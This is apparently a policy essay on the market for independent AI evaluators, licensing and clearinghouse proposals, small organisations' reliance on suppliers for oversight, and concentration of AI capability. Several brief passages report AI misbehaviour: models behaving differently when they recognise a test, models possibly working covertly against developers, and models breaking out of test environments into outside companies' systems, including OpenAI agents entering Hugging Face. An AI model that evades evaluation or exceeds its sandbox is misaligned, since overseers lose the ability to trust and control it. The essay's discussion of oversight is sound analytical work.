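Security is another reason. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that AI companies fear evaluators could carry secrets to rivals. When METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, tested OpenAI's monitoring in the summer of 2026, each sent one researcher. OpenAI escorted both researchers on site and lent them computers that never left the building. Every additional evaluator needs similar arrangements and adds another possible leak. If each evaluator has a 1% chance of a serious leak in a year, a developer's yearly risk is about 2% with two evaluators and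 about 10% with ten.

A shared evaluator is an attractive target for attackers because it holds the secrets of several competitors. METR disclosed two incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to publicly available models, and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Good defences are largely a fixed cost, which again favours evaluators with several clients.

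Reputation is unusually important in AI testing because the science is immature. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Alex Mallen of Redwood, who said it is very difficult to make test results informative beyond the specific settings of the tests. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is notoriously hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Developers and regulators can't easily tell a good test from a bad one, so they are likely to choose an evaluator that other people trust. This makes it hard for a new evaluator to get the clients it needs to earn that trust.

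An evaluator's strong reputation with one group can also hurt it with another. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, is among those who have questioned METR's independence because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. These doubts may help a company like Accenture, which is well known outside AI, enter the market.

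Finally, assessors have few customers. If only five companies meet the FRONTIER Act's highest threshold and each retains one assessor, there are at most five main contracts. An assessor with two of them would lose half its income from them if one client left. Large accounting firms have thousands of clients, so they risk less by offending one.

### Evaluators inside the developers

Most outside testing has taken place shortly before a model's release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do serious damage while its developer is still training it or using it internally. Many risks also depend on the developer's monitoring and procedures, which a test of the finished model can't reveal. And a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

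An embedded evaluator works inside the developer, with access comparable to an employee's. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to admit such evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Later that month, executives of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that includes working with an independent outside auditor or evaluator.

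Anthropic announced its first partner, Accenture, on 18 September. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and safeguards and assess whether models behave as intended. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the deal is not exclusive and that Anthropic expects developers eventually to work with several evaluators at once. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. The descriptions below draw on ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mowshowitz.

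| Evaluator | What it will examine at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training |
| METR | Unwanted behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward); also, under a preliminary agreement, its monitoring |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of whether models behave as intended |

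The four evaluators mostly divide the work rather than repeat each other's checks. If Apollo overlooks a model's ability to deceive, Goodfire might happen to notice it, but nobody has asked Goodfire to repeat Apollo's assessment. The earlier arithmetic on how often two checkers both miss a fault applies only when both are looking for it. Dividing the work gives OpenAI a wider range of expertise, but each question still depends largely on one team.

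The access is also narrower than Altman's promise of "employee-like access" suggested. Six Apollo staff will work at OpenAI for four months. Unless OpenAI agrees otherwise, they may have substantive conversations only with employees it has approved. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

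Some of the terms protect Apollo's independence. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information for security or commercial reasons but has agreed not to do so merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how any redactions limit its conclusions. This is an improvement on the summer pilot, in which METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed from their public summary.

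Restrictions on conversations matter because employees often know where evaluators should look for problems. The investigation of the 737 MAX relied on numerous whistleblowers. In October, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, other employees may now be more cautious about what they tell an evaluator.

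Payment raises a separate problem. More than 100 AI researchers signed a letter on 18 September asking for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". Under the letter's minimum conditions, evaluators should have no other significant business with frontier developers and should accept no payment that depends on their findings. Accenture seems to fail the first condition. According to Anthropic (2025), the two companies formed a joint business group in December 2025 and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Anthropic's Claude models. An unfavourable report could therefore put this wider business at risk, as well as the evaluation contract.

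Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluation work directly, which it justifies by the urgency of the task, but it says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. METR avoids this conflict of interest by relying on donors and declining compensation for risk assessments. It still needs developers to grant access, though, and a developer that disliked its conclusions could stop inviting it.

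### When a shared testing partner fails

Testing can cause harm. An evaluator tests whether a model can break into computer systems by giving it practice targets in an environment that should be sealed off from real systems. In 2026 Meta and Google each disclosed that a model had entered outside companies' systems during tests run with Irregular.

The two disclosures involve the same testing partner and the same type of harm, which makes a shared cause plausible but doesn't identify it. A model can do such harm only if the test environment gives it access to real systems and nobody stops it from using that access. If the partner reused a faulty environment for both clients, one mistake caused both incidents. If each developer set up its own internet connection, the partner may have been only part of the problem.

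Anthropic has disclosed incidents of its own, but a similar outcome is not enough to attribute them to Irregular. If another partner or an internal team ran the tests, the incidents would be evidence of weak containment across the industry, which replacing one supplier would not fix.

To see how sharing a supplier changes the risk, suppose a supplier has a 2% chance each year of using a faulty test environment, and that a fault affects all its clients.

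| | Three developers share one supplier | Three developers use separate suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one developer is affected | 2% | 5.9% |
| Chance that all three are affected | 2% | 0.0008% |
| Average number affected per year | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The average harm is the same, but sharing a supplier concentrates it in fewer, worse years. A shared supplier could still be better if its larger budget made faults less likely. It can also repair one environment for all its clients, and it should recognise a problem at the second developer it has already seen at the first. Confidentiality could remove much of that benefit, because if a contract stops the supplier from telling one client about another's incident, the second developer may keep running the same faulty test.

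The same reasoning applies to missed faults. METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model before its release in June 2026. Two months later, it published an investigation of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. METR was not paid for the investigation, but an organisation that tests a company's models and then investigates the company's accidents may have to judge whether its own tests were good enough. A second experienced evaluator could do one of the two jobs.

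### Licences for competing verifiers

Fathom, an American policy nonprofit, wants governments to license Independent Verification Organizations (IVOs), private bodies that would check whether developers meet public safety standards. The government would set the required outcome, and IVOs would compete to find good ways of testing for it. The government could revoke the licence of an IVO whose work proved inadequate.

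Fathom (2026) says that the FRONTIER Act would license verifiers in this way, with adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk as the single standard. The bill would not write a testing method into law, so verifiers could change their methods as the science improved. Fathom helped draft some of the bill's language, so it is not a neutral judge. Fathom also wants the government to have more power to make developers fix known gaps early, instead of waiting until a catastrophe is imminent.

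California's SB 813 concerns a similar system of licensed verifiers. CNBC reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills involving IVOs in September 2026. One establishes a framework for them and the other creates a state register of AI auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the bills. Connecticut and Virginia have also taken steps towards using IVOs.

A licence could increase or reduce concentration. It gives an unknown evaluator an official sign of quality, partly making up for its lack of reputation. But Accenture could afford an application that costs $1 million in staff time and security upgrades far more easily than a team of ten could. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, argues that government involvement is necessary because evaluators that depend on AI companies for income might otherwise be "rubber-stamping stuff" to keep their clients.

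### What happened to auditors and credit raters

In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy analyst Keller Scholl argues that licensed competition would not prevent rubber-stamping. His main example is the market for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks packaged loans into investments and paid rating agencies to judge how safe they were. If one agency refused to give the top rating, the bank could go to another. The agencies had government approval, but penalties for bad ratings came years later and never threatened their survival. An agency that refused to compete would have lost customers at once.

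Competition can lower standards even if every verifier is honest. Suppose each verifier has a 10% chance of wrongly approving an unsafe model, and their errors are independent. A developer that can keep trying until one approves has the following chance of success:

| Verifiers the developer can try | Chance that at least one approves the unsafe model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 3 | 27% |
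| 5 | 41% |

Independent errors among verifiers are normally an advantage, but here they are a weakness because the developer needs only one favourable opinion. They would be an advantage again if developers had to publish every assessment they commissioned. Reducing the number of verifiers would help less than the table suggests, since even two can be made to compete for a developer's business. The credit rating market, for example, failed even though three agencies dominated it before 2008.

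Company auditing shows a danger at the other extreme: when few firms can do a necessary job, the authorities may be unable to punish one severely without harming its clients. Clients left the accounting firm Arthur Andersen after Enron, an energy company it had audited, collapsed. Scholl writes that governments have since avoided destroying other large accounting firms because they worry about consolidation. He notes that the accountants of FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of only $745,000.

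AI verifiers could become just as hard to replace. If three verifiers had equal shares of the work and one lost its licence, each of the others would have to take on 50% more. With ten verifiers, the increase would be only 11%. A regulator can therefore credibly threaten to revoke a licence only if other verifiers have spare staff, and evaluation staff are scarce. The regulator could prepare for the loss of a verifier by requiring each one to keep records that a successor could use.

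Fathom's best answer to Scholl is that verifiers would be accountable for real-world outcomes, and would lose their licences if their work proved unreliable. That works for frequent failures, but catastrophes are hopefully rare. If a verifier oversaw five developers and each had a 1% chance of a catastrophe in a year, a regulator would wait 20 years on average for the first one. Long before then, a careless verifier could have won most of the market with quicker and cheaper assessments. A regulator could judge verifiers sooner by planting known faults in test models.

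Scholl's title calls the competing-verifier approach a false sense of safety, which may still be too pessimistic given the alternative. Without licensed verifiers, American developers would continue to choose their own evaluators. They could shop around just as freely, and the evaluators would have no licence to lose. Scholl's argument is stronger against treating an IVO's certificate as proof of safety, especially where it protects a developer from lawsuits. Under Fathom's original framework, developers that opt in and are certified would gain partial protection from some forms of liability.

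### A clearinghouse

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes to stop developers from choosing their auditors. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditing firms, collect fees from developers that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. This would prevent developers from rewarding a lenient auditor with more work or trying different auditors until one gave a favourable result.

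Pooled fees could also help small auditors enter the market. A new firm with good staff but no commercial contacts would get work from the clearinghouse, and no single developer would control its income. It would still have to meet the accreditation standards, and developers would still have to trust it with their secrets.

Scholl objects to random assignment because it removes the reward for better work. If every accredited auditor gets the same number of assignments, none gains by inventing a better test. The clearinghouse could reduce this problem by giving more assignments to firms that find more planted faults, without letting developers choose their auditors. But it would have to cap each firm's share, or the best performer might audit everyone.

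The opt-in fee is a more serious weakness, because a developer that expects a bad result can refuse to join. The scheme would need a legal requirement, or customers and insurers who insisted on a neutral audit. The clearinghouse would also concentrate the power to decide who examines whom. The Federation of American Scientists itself expects recent Supreme Court decisions to weaken the independence of federal agencies. A government that distrusted METR, for example, could refuse to accredit it, and METR would then lose access to every participating developer.

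## Do smaller organisations depend on large platforms for their oversight?

Few of the organisations that use AI could hire an evaluator like METR. A small clinic that buys a note-writing tool relies on its suppliers' checks and on what its own staff notice. The suppliers and the clinic can each see some faults that the other cannot. Surveys suggest that small independent organisations often don't do their share of the checking, which makes them depend on suppliers even for checks that suppliers are badly placed to make.

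### One clinic and its suppliers

A clinic whose 12 doctors write 30,000 appointment notes a year might subscribe to a tool that drafts each note from a recording. A small software company sells the tool, which sends the recording to a large developer's model running in a cloud company's data centre.

| Check | Who can make it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Train the model not to invent symptoms | Developer | Only the developer controls the training |
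| Spot a criminal using stolen accounts at 50 clinics | Developer or cloud company | Each clinic sees one odd request |
| Withdraw a faulty model from all customers | Developer | The clinic can only stop using it itself |
| Decide whether the drafts suit this clinic's patients | Clinic | The answer depends on who the patients are and how doctors use the notes |
| Notice that a draft misreads what a patient meant | Clinic | The doctor was in the room |
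| Test a sample of drafts for errors | Any of them | The tester needs only the drafts and the recordings |

Open-weight models are an exception. A deployer with enough skill can retrain one, and the developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

The developer's view across customers is a great strength and one reason why automated monitors favour scale, but averages can hide a local problem. Suppose the tool makes a serious error in 8% of notes for patients whose accent was rare in the training data, and in 1% of notes for everyone else. If patients with such accents account for 1% of appointments across all customers, the supplier will measure an error rate of 1.07%. At a clinic that produces 30,000 notes a year, where these patients account for 30% of appointments, the rate is 3.1%. That is about 930 notes with serious errors a year, instead of the 320 that the supplier's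 figure implies.

The clinic could discover this by comparing 400 notes with their recordings. It would expect about 12 errors, rather than the four implied by the supplier's rate. At 15 minutes a note, this would take 100 hours, which 12 doctors could probably spare. The clinic would also need someone who knows how to draw the sample and decide what counts as an error. It would have to repeat the test when the developer changed the model.

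### How much checking organisations do

The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025), by the IAPP and Credo AI, contains the broadest survey. The IAPP is an association for privacy and AI governance professionals, and Credo AI sells AI governance software, so both gain if companies take the subject seriously. More than 670 people in 45 countries and territories responded in spring 2024, and 77% said their organisation was working on AI governance. The report breaks down by size the organisations that were and weren't doing so, and the table converts those figures into the approximate share of organisations of each size that were.

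| Employees | Share working on AI governance |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 | 46% |
| 100 to 999 | 64% |
| 1,000 to 4,999 | 82% |
| 5,000 to 24,999 | 79% |
| 25,000 or more | 93% |

The first row covers only about 50 respondents. Small organisations were also less likely to use AI, so some of them had no AI to govern. "Working on AI governance" can mean anything from writing a policy to testing every model.

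Larger organisations had bigger budgets, but many still found them too small. Across the whole sample, 64% called their budget insufficient. Complaints were less common only at budgets of $1 million or more, and 55% of organisations with $1 million to $4.9 million still said they needed more. The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* notes that large companies can divide the work among several specialists, while small ones look for one person who can do all of it.

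That person may already have another role. In the same survey, 57% expected their privacy staff to become more involved in AI governance. According to the 2026 privacy survey by ISACA, another professional association, the median privacy team shrank from eight people to five in a year. ISACA's figure isn't broken down by company size, but a team of five has little time to take on AI governance as well.

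Surveys of American hospitals offer better evidence because they cover particular checks. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analyses answers from 2,253 hospitals, about half of those approached. The American Hospital Association ran the survey with funding from the federal health technology office, where the researchers work. The table covers hospitals that used predictive AI, such as software that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis. It appears to show the share of these hospitals that checked all or most of their models, since the figures match the national totals for that group.

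| Type of hospital, 2024 | Checked accuracy | Checked for bias | Evaluated or monitored after introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Member of a multi-hospital group | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| 400 beds or more | 74% | 61% | 65% |

Whether a hospital belongs to a group matters much more than how many beds it has. The gap in accuracy checks is 35 percentage points between group members and independent hospitals, but only nine between the largest and smallest hospitals. A 60-bed hospital in a group can presumably use analysts at the group's headquarters, and so get the benefits of scale.

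The gap may exaggerate how well groups know their local patients. The survey question covered tests on data from "your hospital or health system", so a small hospital could answer yes if headquarters had tested the model on patients in another city, even though that test would not reveal a problem like the rare accent.

The share of group-member hospitals that checked accuracy rose from 66% in 2023 to 76% in 2024, while the share of independent hospitals that did so went from 44% to 41%. That small fall could easily be chance, because only about 170 independent hospitals in the 2024 sample used predictive AI, but there is no sign that independent hospitals were catching up.

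Technical skill probably explains part of the difference. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* describes a study in which hospitals that developed their own models were more likely to test models locally. The researchers suggested that developing and testing models require similar expertise. In Chang and colleagues' data for 2024, 55% of group members with predictive AI had developed some of it themselves, compared with 23% of independent hospitals. Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota School of Public Health warns that this divide threatens patient safety, because hospitals with few resources may use models designed for other hospitals' patients and be unable to evaluate them.

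### When a duty on the deployer lowers safety

A legislator who saw these figures might require deployers to do more. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show with a mathematical model how this could make products less safe. A general developer moves first and brings a technology to safety level a. A specialist, such as the company that sells the note-writing tool, then adapts it and raises safety to a final level b. Customers pay more for safer products, and the two companies share the revenue:

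developer's profit = δrb − c₀a²

specialist's profit = (1 − δ)rb − c₁(b − a)²

Here r is the revenue from each unit of safety, δ is the developer's share of that revenue, and c₀ and c₁ set the two companies' costs. Squaring makes each further gain in safety cost more than the last.

Suppose r, c₀ and c₁ are all 1 and the companies split revenue equally. Each company then earns 0.5 per extra unit of safety, and its marginal cost is twice the amount of safety it has already added. Each stops adding safety at 0.25, where its marginal cost reaches 0.5, so the product's total safety is 0.5. The table compares this outcome with those under two sets of legal minimums.

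| | No rules | Specialist must reach 0.49 | Developer must reach 0.5, specialist 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety added by the developer | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Safety added by the specialist | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.5 |
| Final safety | 0.5 | 0.49 | 1 |
| Developer's profit | 0.188 | 0.245 | 0.25 |
| Specialist's profit | 0.188 | 0.005 | 0.25 |

The weak rule sets a minimum slightly below the safety level the companies would have reached without it. But the developer now knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 to sell the product, so it stops spending on safety and leaves all the work to the specialist. The specialist complies because a tiny profit is better than none. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect, so a badly chosen rule could lower safety by up to a quarter. If the minimum is below 0.375, the developer earns more by spending on safety as it did before.

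In Laufer and colleagues' own version of the example, the companies first bargain over how to share the revenue. Final safety is again 0.49, but the developer takes about 88% of the revenue and the specialist makes no profit.

A stricter rule that applies only to the specialist does raise safety. When the minimum is 0.6, the developer adds only about 0.05, just enough to keep the specialist in business, and the specialist's profit falls to zero. So a duty that applies only to the smaller company can transfer money to the larger one even when it raises safety.

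Imposing legal safety duties on both the developer and the specialist can benefit both companies. Each would gain if both spent more on safety, but the specialist decides last and would do better by breaking a promise to spend more. A legal minimum removes that incentive, so the developer can invest, confident that the specialist will do its part.

Laufer and colleagues prove that these results don't depend on the particular numbers. If costs take this form and both companies get some of the revenue, some weak rule for the specialist will lower safety, and some pair of slightly higher minimums will raise safety and both companies' profits. In a later version of the paper, where companies invest in performance as well as safety, they find that rules can also backfire when they cover both companies, but not when they cover only the developer.

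The model has not been tested against real companies, and two of its assumptions matter here. It treats safety work by the developer and the specialist as interchangeable. That is reasonable for testing drafts, which either can do, but the clinic's supplier can't make up for poor training with more testing. If a product can't meet the minimum without the developer's work, the developer has to do it or lose the sale. The model also assumes that customers recognise safety and pay for it. A clinic that never checks its notes can't tell a tool with a 1% error rate from one with 3%, so it has no reason to pay more for the better one.

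The EU AI Act comes closer to the arrangement that does best in the model, because it covers developers as well as companies further down the chain. But a deployer that builds on one of the cheaper AI models, whose developers have mostly paperwork duties, may be closer to the case where regulation falls only on the specialist.

### Cloud companies as overseers

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose that governments use cloud companies to oversee the biggest users of computing power. Training an advanced model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and many developers rent them. Cloud companies could therefore do for AI some of what banks do against money laundering, when they identify customers, keep records and block suspicious transfers. The proposal gives them four roles:

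- protect models and data from theft;
- record who uses large amounts of computing power;
- verify customers' identities and some facts about what they run;
- cut off customers that break the rules.

To bill their customers, cloud companies already collect much of the information needed for oversight. According to Heim and colleagues, the companies could probably use it to tell whether a customer is training a large model or running a finished one, and how much computing power the job has used. Without access to the customer's code and data, the companies can't currently tell what data the customer trained the model on or whether the customer ran a particular safety test.

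This scheme would help the clinic only indirectly, if it made developers more careful. Heim and colleagues want it to cover only very large computing jobs, costing tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more, to limit the burden on everyone else. A record of computing use also can't show whether a medical note is right.

The United States took a first step in 2023, when Executive Order 14110 called for cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report those that trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the record-keeping to American customers and add the verifying and enforcing roles. The Commerce Department proposed detailed rules in January 2024 but had not finalised them when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The state frontier laws passed since then put their main duties on developers. Regulators therefore depend heavily on developers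 to tell them whether they have crossed a computing threshold, and cloud companies' records would help regulators check those claims.

The comparison would be weakest for cloud companies that train advanced models themselves or have close partnerships with companies that do, which include several of the largest. Google, for instance, would have to report on its own AI researchers. Heim and colleagues would also apply the rules to internal use, but the regulator would then need its own way to check the cloud company. A cloud company that also sells AI could learn how much computing power its rivals are using, and it has a commercial reason to find fault with them. Heim and colleagues expect the effect on competition to be limited, because the scheme would cover few companies.

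### What the small organisation gives up

A supplier that also does the checking can make it hard to leave. For hospitals, the supplier with the strongest position is usually the company that provides their electronic health records. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, used the 2025 edition of the hospital survey, with 2,203 hospitals, to see where their AI comes from. The answer varies greatly with the task:

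| Use of AI | Hospitals with this use that rely on one type of source |
|---|---|
| Drafting messages to patients in the hospital's online portal | 77% use only their records company's tools |
| Writing discharge summaries | 67% use only their records company's tools |
| Interpreting medical images | 73% use only other sources |
| Chatbots for patients | 83% use only other sources |

Hospitals seem to depend most on the records company when a tool has to work closely with the patient's record. They have more choice for other tools, and 85% of hospitals with generative AI used at least some from third parties. Independent hospitals had fewer alternatives. After adjusting for other differences, Richwine and colleagues found that hospitals in a group were 11 percentage points more likely than independent ones to use third-party predictive models and 43 points more likely to develop their own.

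Organisations that depend on a large platform don't always do less checking of their own. In Chang and colleagues' data, 80% of hospitals that used the leading health-records company had checked the accuracy of their models, compared with 52% of those that used its competitors. The leading company may supply better testing tools, or its customers may be richer and more often part of a hospital group.

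The conflict of interest is harder to measure. A supplier that monitors its own tool chooses what to count as an error and which customers to average over. It could honestly report the 1.07% in the earlier example, and it has little reason to look for the clinic where the rate is 3.1%. The supplier will still find rare faults that no clinic could, but the clinic needs enough skill to question the supplier's figures.

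The clinic also needs that skill when it renews the contract. If nobody on its staff has tested a tool for five years, it will have to choose between suppliers on price and reputation, which favours the best-known one. Keeping the skill may not require a team that can train models. About half of the hospitals that used AI in 2025 said they had developed some of it themselves, and Richwine and colleagues think this mostly meant adapting commercial models, for example by writing better instructions. If that work is enough to teach staff how to test a model, even a small hospital could afford to keep the skill.

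## Does oversight put AI capability into fewer hands, or would it gather there anyway?

A clinic relies on a large developer's model because few organisations can afford to train their own. That might be true even if no law, contract or company policy required oversight. Oversight concentrates capability only if it leaves fewer developers in the market, or fewer people with access to the best models, than training costs alone would.

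### The cost of training a model

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) divides the cost of a large AI model into three parts. Pre-training, in which the model learns from vast amounts of text and other data, is a very large fixed cost. Fine-tuning adds a smaller fixed cost for each use, and running the finished model costs little per answer. The paper cites an estimate that the computing for Google's Gemini Ultra cost about $130 million in 2023, which comes to 13 cents an answer if spread over a billion answers and 0.13 cents if spread over 100 billion. There are also economies of scope, because the same model can do different tasks, such as checking code and planning a holiday.

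The fixed cost of developing the most advanced AI models has been rising fast, with spending on computing roughly tripling each year over 15 years. If it kept growing at that rate, a successor to Gemini Ultra would cost about $3.8 billion in 2026 and $350 billion in 2030. Korinek and Vipra expect the growth to slow eventually, because an industry can't grow faster than the economy forever.

Data and skilled people add to the advantage of size. A company that owns a search engine or a video site can train on material its rivals can't get. Developers can partly replace such material with synthetic data generated by other AI models, but that takes more computing power. Researchers like to work where they have plenty of computing power and good colleagues, so a new company usually has to pay extra to lure them away.

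A simple inequality shows how these costs limit the number of developers. Let M be what all customers pay for AI in a year, minus the cost of running the models, and let F be what one developer must spend in a year to keep up with the best. If every developer has to cover its costs, then:

number of developers ≤ M / F

If the market is worth $60 billion and training costs $10 billion, there is room for six firms. If training costs then triple, there is room for four firms if the market doubles and eight if it quadruples. Korinek and Vipra think it is unclear whether training costs or the market will grow faster.

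### What could tip the market

A market tips when one company's lead reinforces itself until rivals can't catch up. Korinek and Vipra compare AI models with online platforms, where this has often happened.

| Force | Online platforms | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Economies of scale and scope | Large | Large, with fixed costs rising much faster |
| Network effects | Strong, since users come for other users | Weak, since one user gains little when another joins |
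| Data from users | Improves matching | Gives extra training data, but isn't the main source of quality |
| Habit | Keeps users from switching | Keeps users from switching |
| Better tools for building the next product | Not a distinct force | Possibly strong |

The last force is called the intelligence feedback loop. A developer with the best model can use it to write code and run experiments for the next one. If this makes its research 20% faster than a rival's, it does in six months what takes the rival 7.2 months. The lead would keep growing as long as further progress didn't become much harder and rivals had no comparable tools.

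None of these forces depends on safety rules. Korinek and Vipra also see a risk that large technology companies will control what developers need. Microsoft, for example, had invested close to $14 billion in OpenAI and was its only cloud supplier.

### A crowded market on a narrow base

No single developer has come to dominate the market for models so far. According to Korinek and Vipra, GPT-4 had a clear lead in September 2023, but 16 developers had models that outperformed its original version by November 2024. *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 policy brief from the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries), covers more recent developments.

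| | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of language models | 9 (January 2024) | 47 (April 2026) |
| Language models in active use | 22 (January 2024) | 453 (April 2026) |
| Developers offering the best available quality at some price | 2 | 8, three years later |

Quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. A developer typically stays among the eight for only a few months before a competitor offers better quality or a lower price.

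Counting developers can mislead, though. If nine developers had equal market shares, the squares of their percentage shares would add up to about 1,100. If three of 47 developers held 30% each and the rest shared the remaining 10%, the total would be about 2,700, so the market would be far more concentrated despite having about five times as many developers. The OECD acknowledges that good data on market shares are hard to find.

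The industries that supply AI developers are already concentrated. In 2023, Nvidia had 90% of the market for the chips that most developers use, and three companies had 74% of the cloud market. The five largest American technology companies spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, and forecasters expect them to spend $660 billion in 2026. Most of the frontier laws came after 2023, so they can't have caused the concentration in chips and cloud services.

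*Competition in the age of AI* (2026), a study of company-level data, reports that sales tend to be more concentrated where AI innovation is also more concentrated. It also finds that large incumbents frequently buy AI start-ups, so new companies do not necessarily become lasting rivals. These findings are correlations, and they fit the training-cost explanation at least as well as one based on oversight.

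### Four months behind

Open-weight models limit concentration because anyone with suitable computers can run them. Epoch AI, a research group that measures progress in AI, combines many tests into one index of capability. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points on this index. That is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the lag at three months and seven points.

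An increase in the lag from three months to four is too small to show a trend. An average can also hide areas where open-weight models are further behind. Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, puts the lag at about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly and six to seven months in hacking ability. A model trained to do well on well-known tests will also appear closer to the frontier than it is in ordinary use.

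The lag can be short even when training costs are high, because followers can learn from the leaders' published methods and train on answers from the leaders' models. Building a comparable model may therefore cost them much less than it cost the leaders.

### Do large firms speed progress?

Some economists would not worry about a market with a few large developers. Jamison (2026) argues that regulators get cause and effect backwards, because innovation shapes a market more than the number of firms shapes innovation. His article, *In AI, Bigger Firms Mean Faster Progress*, was written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. He cites studies finding that mergers in hard drives and cloud computing often came with more research spending or better products, and that other companies used and cited technologies more widely after a large firm had acquired them.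 He wants the burden of proof to fall on those who would block a deal.

Mergers are imperfect evidence here because firms choose when to merge. Jamison makes this point about drug companies, where the apparent fall in research after mergers disappears once researchers account for that choice, but the same caution applies to the studies he favors. He also describes start-ups that innovate more because they hope a large company will buy them, which would raise both innovation and concentration.

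If Jamison is right, a concentrated market does less economic harm than critics fear, and oversight that added to concentration would reduce innovation less than they fear. But his argument is about the speed of progress, and it doesn't address who gets to use the results or whether people can check them in time.

### Secure weights and licences

Oversight can further concentrate AI capability by requiring developers to protect their models' weights (the trained parameters) from theft. Much of the cost is fixed, since a company with ten times the customers doesn't need to spend ten times as much on guards, separate networks and background checks. Suppose good protection costs $100 million a year. That would raise costs by 1% for a developer that spends $10 billion a year on AI, and by 50% for one that spends $200 million.

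Requiring developers to keep their weights secret would have a far bigger effect, because open-weight developers give their weights away and no amount of money would let them comply. That requirement might be justified for a model that could cause a catastrophe, but it would remove the followers that are now only a few months behind the leading developers.

Licensing, in which a developer needs official permission to train or release a model, favours large developers mainly through delay. Compliance costs little next to training a leading model, but such a model stays among the best for only a few months, and a three-month wait could use up most of that time. A large developer can sell its older models while it waits, but a newcomer with a single model has no sales until it gets the licence and may run out of money first.

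Officials can also cut off access abruptly. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply at once, Anthropic had to disable them for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). In the short run this hurt a leading developer but not its rivals. A lasting ban would concentrate capability among US nationals.

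### Staged access to Claude Mythos

Staged access means releasing a model, or some of its abilities, only to selected users at first. The clearest case is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit flaws in software better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a flaw the model had found in a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. Anthropic kept the model from the public so that defenders could repair such flaws before attackers had similar tools.

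| Date in 2026 | Who gained access | On what terms |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorgan Chase and Microsoft, and over 40 other organisations | They build or maintain critical software |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations, in more than 15 countries | An attack on their code could be catastrophic, and they meet Anthropic's security requirements |
| 21 August | Business customers of Claude Security, a scanning product | They can scan code they own and see the findings, but can't question the model directly |
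| 6 October | Security professionals who apply and qualify | Anthropic grants one of three levels of access |

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of the organisations that joined in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing whom to protect first on this basis is sensible, but it favours large organisations. A small company whose software runs in 50 clinics would not qualify, even if it needed help more. Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would need such tools. If the number is 200,000, the roughly 200 participants in June were 0.1% of them.

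Anthropic also offered the selected organisations up to $100 million in free use, and donated $4 million to groups that secure open-source software. Open-source projects are often small and run by volunteers, so part of the programme reached people with little money.

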